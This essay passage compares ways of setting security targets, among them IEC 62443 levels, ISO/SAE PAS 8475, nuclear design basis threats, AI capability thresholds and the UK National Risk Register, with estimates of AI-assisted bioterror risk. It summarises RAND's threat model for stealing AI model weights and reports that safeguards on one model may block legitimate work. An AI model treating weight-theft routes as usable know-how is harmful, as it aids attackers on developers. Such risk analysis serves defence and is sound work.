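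European railway documents also keep safety and security apart. CENELEC's *CLC/TS 50701* (2021), a technical specification for railway cybersecurity, covers the additional requirements that arise from threats and leaves functional safety requirements to other standards. Braband (2023) again defended this separation in *Safety vs. Security*. *SP SEC Initial Risk Assessment* (2026), from Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership, rates the worst-case impact of a successful attack.

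## Targets that do not need a probability of attack

The German railway guideline that Braband supports bases a security level on the attackers a system has to withstand. Nuclear regulators assume that an attack takes place and ask whether the defences would stop it. AI developers add safeguards once a model has a certain ability. None of these methods requires an estimate of how often attacks will happen, which is the parameter for which there is least evidence. But somebody still has to choose the attacker, the attack or the ability, and it is hard to choose sensibly without some idea of what is likely.

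### Naming the attacker

In the IEC 62443 series, each security level corresponds to a kind of attacker. The lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026) give examples:

| Level | What the system must resist | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | Unintentional errors |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with low resources | Amateurs using other people's tools, disgruntled employees |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks with moderate resources | Activist hackers, organised crime |
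| 4 | Deliberate attacks with high resources | States |

The owner of a plant groups equipment with similar risks into zones and sets a target level for each zone. A water company might choose level 2 for its billing computers and level 3 for the equipment that adds chlorine. Designers then look for systems that can meet the target. The company can test the result by hiring people with roughly the skills and budget of a criminal gang and seeing whether they get in.

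The test can't show whether level 3 was the right choice. According to IEC, owners assign target levels based on threat and risk, so they still have to judge how likely an attack is. A company that chooses level 2 has decided either that organised criminals are unlikely to attack or that stopping them would cost too much, but the level doesn't record which.

PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, from an engineering website, makes the related objection that levels based on an attacker's skills and resources are hard to compare with a company's other risks, such as fires. Many companies therefore define the levels by consequences, starting with zones that need no protection because nothing serious could happen there. This helps a company compare the severity of fires and attacks, but not their likelihood.

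AI also makes attackers harder to classify. PERA describes a level 3 attacker as having sophisticated means, knowledge of industrial control systems, and moderate resources and motivation. A disgruntled employee with a capable AI model might have the means and the knowledge but very little money. The owner could assume that every attacker has the best AI model available, but would then need to review the levels whenever a better one came out.

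Developers can also set targets for safeguards against misuse by a particular attacker, as Clymer and colleagues do with their novice. But a target based on one attacker does not cover anyone more determined. In the earlier example, people who persisted for a year accounted for most of the successes with the guarded model, and a developer who planned for a novice who gives up after four months would miss them.

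### A target for road vehicles

Car engineers are turning the attack feasibility rating into a target of this kind. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025), a set of slides from an industry association, defines targeted attack feasibility as the rating engineers expect after applying security controls. The targeted rating therefore describes how hard the engineers intend to make an attack.

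In the earlier illustration, a proficient person with AI could attack the gateway computer within a month, which gives a sum of 11 points and a high feasibility rating. Suppose the manufacturer sets a target of very low feasibility, which requires at least 25 points. If new controls made the attack take six months, the sum would be 17 + 3 + 4 = 24, one point short. If they made it take longer than six months, the sum would be 26, which meets the target.

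However, a car that meets the target when it leaves the factory may not meet it for long. If a later AI model lets the same person finish in a month again, the sum falls back to 11. The manufacturer also has to decide which attacks justify such a demanding target. It can base that decision on an attack's impact, but a target based only on impact and difficulty does not reflect how many people want to carry out the attack.

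ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which introduces the idea, has taken longer than planned. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards institute, lists a draft dated July 2026. The 2025 draft included targeted attack feasibility only in an informative annex, which does not bind manufacturers.

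The draft also contains three cybersecurity assurance levels: basic, intermediate and advanced. A higher level requires engineers to check their work more thoroughly, formally and independently. A manufacturer needs both an assurance level and a targeted attack feasibility, because the first covers what Blanquart and colleagues call conformity and the second covers effectiveness.

### Protecting the model itself

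A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's safeguards, just as someone who downloads published weights does. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examines how to prevent such thefts. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5).

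"Securing AI Model Weights" identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, estimates how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker, and defines five security levels. A developer can use these to look for the weakest point in its defenses. If a criminal gang can't break the encryption but can bribe an employee, better encryption won't protect the weights from that gang.

Halstead and Righetti's estimates for similar groups suggest that a developer that could stop everyone except the state-level teams would still face between 15 and 55 possible attackers. That is far fewer than the million or so hobbyists, but these attackers are the most capable, and the count doesn't show how many of them want the weights.

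RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to the ideas and methods behind AI models. It covers 44 ways to obtain these insights, including some that need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework describes the security a developer would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker. The developer decides whether the insight is worth protecting from that attacker.

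### Assuming that the attack happens

Nuclear regulators have to protect plants against attacks that are too rare to count, so they use a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant's protection must be able to defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* explains how to write one and covers both physical attacks and attacks on computers. *The Impact of Implementing the Design Basis Threat Concept* (Garcêz, Lima and colleagues, 2025) connects Brazil's use of the method to a 2005 treaty amendment on protecting nuclear material, which Brazil ratified in 2022.

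A state first assesses which groups might attack and what they could do, then describes the attackers that reactor operators must plan for. A hypothetical description is six people with rifles and explosives, helped by one employee. The operator designs fences, alarms and guard patrols to stop them, and the regulator can test these with mock attacks. If the mock attackers reach the reactor's safety equipment in one exercise out of ten, the chance of success given an attack is very roughly 10%. Multiplying this by the damage a successful attack would cause gives the risk conditional on an attack, which can be calculated without estimating how likely an attack is.

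The same approach could work for AI. A regulator could describe an attacker, such as a science graduate with $100,000 and three months, and limit how much a model with its safeguards on may help that person. Testers could measure that help in an experiment like the one Righetti proposes.

But a conditional risk can't tell a defender how to divide money between different threats. Righetti's estimates for epidemics caused by lone attackers with AI show why:

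| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt causes an epidemic | 5.4% | 0.73% |
| Attempts per year | 0.045 | 1.2 |
| Epidemics per year | 0.24% | 0.87% |

Suppose a government can afford to halve either the PhDs' chance of success or the graduates', but not both. Halving the graduates' chance would prevent 3.6 times as many epidemics, because graduates make about 27 times as many attempts, while an attempt by a PhD is only about seven times as dangerous. An official who looked only at conditional risk would choose to halve the PhDs' chance instead.

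Conditional risk also does not account for changes in how many people attempt an attack. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the chance that an average attempt causes an epidemic from about 0.07% to 0.26%, a factor of four. The number of attempts also doubles, so the annual risk rises by a factor of eight.

A defender who doesn't know the attack rate can still calculate how high it would have to be for a measure to pay for itself, as in the earlier example of the £2 million safeguard. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the actual rate is above or below this threshold than to estimate it exactly. They still have to make some judgement about frequency, which the design basis threat alone does not include. The NRC's study of sabotage set such threat descriptions aside for this reason.

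### Acting on what a model can do

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability at which a developer has to strengthen a model's safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for cyber capability, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them without human intervention.

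In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations and concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

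The evidence that triggers the threshold is about the model's abilities, not who would misuse them, but the threshold's wording still leaves room for interpretation. The formal definition requires a model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI's announcement describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. A model that needed a person's help two or three times during an attack would fit the announcement but arguably not the definition. The words "many" and "hardened" are also open to interpretation.

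The threshold also contains an unstated judgement about likelihood. If nobody wanted to attack critical systems, or if defenders always fixed the flaws first, a model could meet the definition and still cause little harm. By requiring stronger safeguards at this level, OpenAI assumes that enough capable attackers would use the model, and succeed often enough, to justify those safeguards. It makes a similar assumption about less capable models at the High level.

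Legitimate users bear some of that burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer could measure how often this happens, but it can't weigh those interruptions against the attacks prevented without estimating how many attacks there would be.

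Righetti's biological threshold, a rise of 10 percentage points in science graduates' success rate at making a virus, has the same gap. At that threshold, graduates might cause an epidemic about once a century or once in several thousand years, depending on how many of them try and what other obstacles they face. The threshold also stays the same when those conditions change, for instance if companies stop screening orders for dangerous DNA.

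Still, the case for capability thresholds is strong. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has misused it, but it can already test what the model is able to do. Other laboratories can repeat those tests and dispute the results. Nobody can check an estimated attempt rate this way, so a developer under commercial pressure could pick a convenient rate more easily than it could deny that its model had taken over a test network.

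### From a tolerable risk to a threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limiting the likelihood and severity of harm, as other industries do, instead of limiting what a model can do. They found that AI companies did not seem to use such risk thresholds for high-stakes decisions about developing and releasing models.

A company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk from a model and comparing it with the threshold, or indirectly, to decide where to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues mainly favour the indirect use for now, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The company would then base most of its decisions on capability tests, but it would have a reason for where it set the capability threshold.

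With the parameters of the adapted risk graph, the calculation is short:

highest acceptable technical success = tolerable frequency ÷ (attempts per year × failure of the remaining bottlenecks)

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 0.1% chance per year of an epidemic caused by science graduates. In Righetti's model, the remaining bottlenecks fail 6.6% of the time for this group. The result depends on the attempt rate:

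| Attempts per year | Highest acceptable technical success | Annual risk at 11% technical success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (Righetti's main estimate, with AI) | 1.3% | 0.87% |
| 0.04 (his appendix's lowest rate, doubled by AI) | 38% | 0.03% |

Righetti's capability threshold corresponds to a success rate of 11%. At the higher attempt rate, this threshold is far too lenient to meet the regulator's limit, and even the 1% success rate without AI nearly reaches that limit. At the lower attempt rate, the threshold is stricter than the limit requires.

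Both sides can use this table. A supporter of capability thresholds would point out that the evidence can't distinguish 1.3% from 38%, so the calculation gives a developer very little guidance. A supporter of risk thresholds would reply that the annual risk at 11% is either 0.87% or 0.03% whether or not anyone calculates it. A developer who picks 11% without calculating the risk accepts one of these risks without knowing which, and nobody else can question the choice because the assumptions behind it are not written down.

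The reply is a convincing reason to publish the calculation, but a less convincing reason to let the result decide whether to release a model, since two honest analysts could reach opposite decisions. Publishing the calculation does show that they disagree about the attempt rate.

### The estimate that Europe asks for

European regulators have moved towards asking for such estimates. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Anderljung, one of the three who wrote about risk thresholds, was a vice-chair. The chairs and vice-chairs jointly describe the Code as a voluntary tool that providers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act.

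According to the US research centre CSET, a provider develops scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified and tests the model with benchmarks, attempts to break its safeguards, and studies of how much the model helps people. The provider also models how a scenario might unfold after release, then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. It should update the analysis with what it learns from monitoring the released model.

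For deliberate misuse, the provider also has to assume something about how many people would try. A provider that follows the Code can't leave this assumption out just because the evidence is poor.

The Code weakens the requirement by allowing providers to express an estimate in words. If two providers both called a risk "low", a regulator would have to ask each for its assumptions to compare them.

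### One scale for attacks and accidents

The British government's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, rates the likelihood and impact of serious risks to the country, with deliberate and accidental harm on the same scale. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July.

Each risk has a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that officials consider plausible once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, explains how they estimate the chance that it will happen. For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into a single percentage. Both kinds of risk receive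 a score:

| Score | Chance within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

This lets officials compare an attack with an accident with similar effects. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* puts the larger chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in the same cell of its risk matrix as a failure of the national electricity transmission system. The 2026 edition has separate entries for a cyberattack on data infrastructure and for other disruption to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also lists new scenarios for attacks on water infrastructure and police systems.

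The scores are less comparable than they look because attacks are assessed over two years and everything else over five. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains that the period for attacks is shorter because malicious threats can change much more quickly. An attack with a 2.5% chance over two years scores 3. At the same rate, its chance over five years would be 6.1%, which would score 4 for an accident. An attack can therefore have about two and a half times the annual rate of an accident with the same score.

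Officials also combine some sensitive risks into groups and plot the average of their scores, which protects secret information. A group containing one attack with a likelihood score of 5 and another with a score of 1 would appear at 3, which means a chance of 1% to 5%. But the chance of at least one of the two attacks would be above 25%, so a reader who takes the group's score as the chance of any attack in it could badly underestimate that chance.

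The register has no score for AI itself. The 2026 guide treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk (a long-term problem rather than a single event), and the government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. But departments must show how AI affects the acute risks they score. The guide mentions that AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the barrier to entry, so a better model should raise the capability part of the rating for attacks. The published score doesn't show how much of it is due to AI.

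Righetti's estimates for AI without further safeguards can be placed on this scale. They cover the whole world, so the following figures assume that every epidemic would reach Britain and count as a national emergency:

| Estimate with AI | Chance per year | Chance over two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 90% range | 0.15% | 0.3% | 2 |
| Median | 1.05% | 2.1% | 3 |
| High end of the 90% range | 12.75% | 24% | 4 |

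The estimate spans three of the five scores, just as it spanned three of the four safety integrity levels. Unlike a risk graph, the register can show this uncertainty, because officials give each score a confidence rating and draw uncertainty lines around its position on the matrix.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. The 2026 guide gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5% to 25% chance over five years, or roughly 1% to 6% a year. Hospitals and vaccine programmes are useful whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate, so a health department can plan for the combined risk. If it already expects a pandemic, it may not need to change its plans much when lone attackers add 0.15 or even 1 percentage point to the annual risk. An AI developer's safeguards affect only the risk of a deliberate epidemic, so the developer can't rely on the better evidence about natural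 pandemics to decide how strong those safeguards should be.
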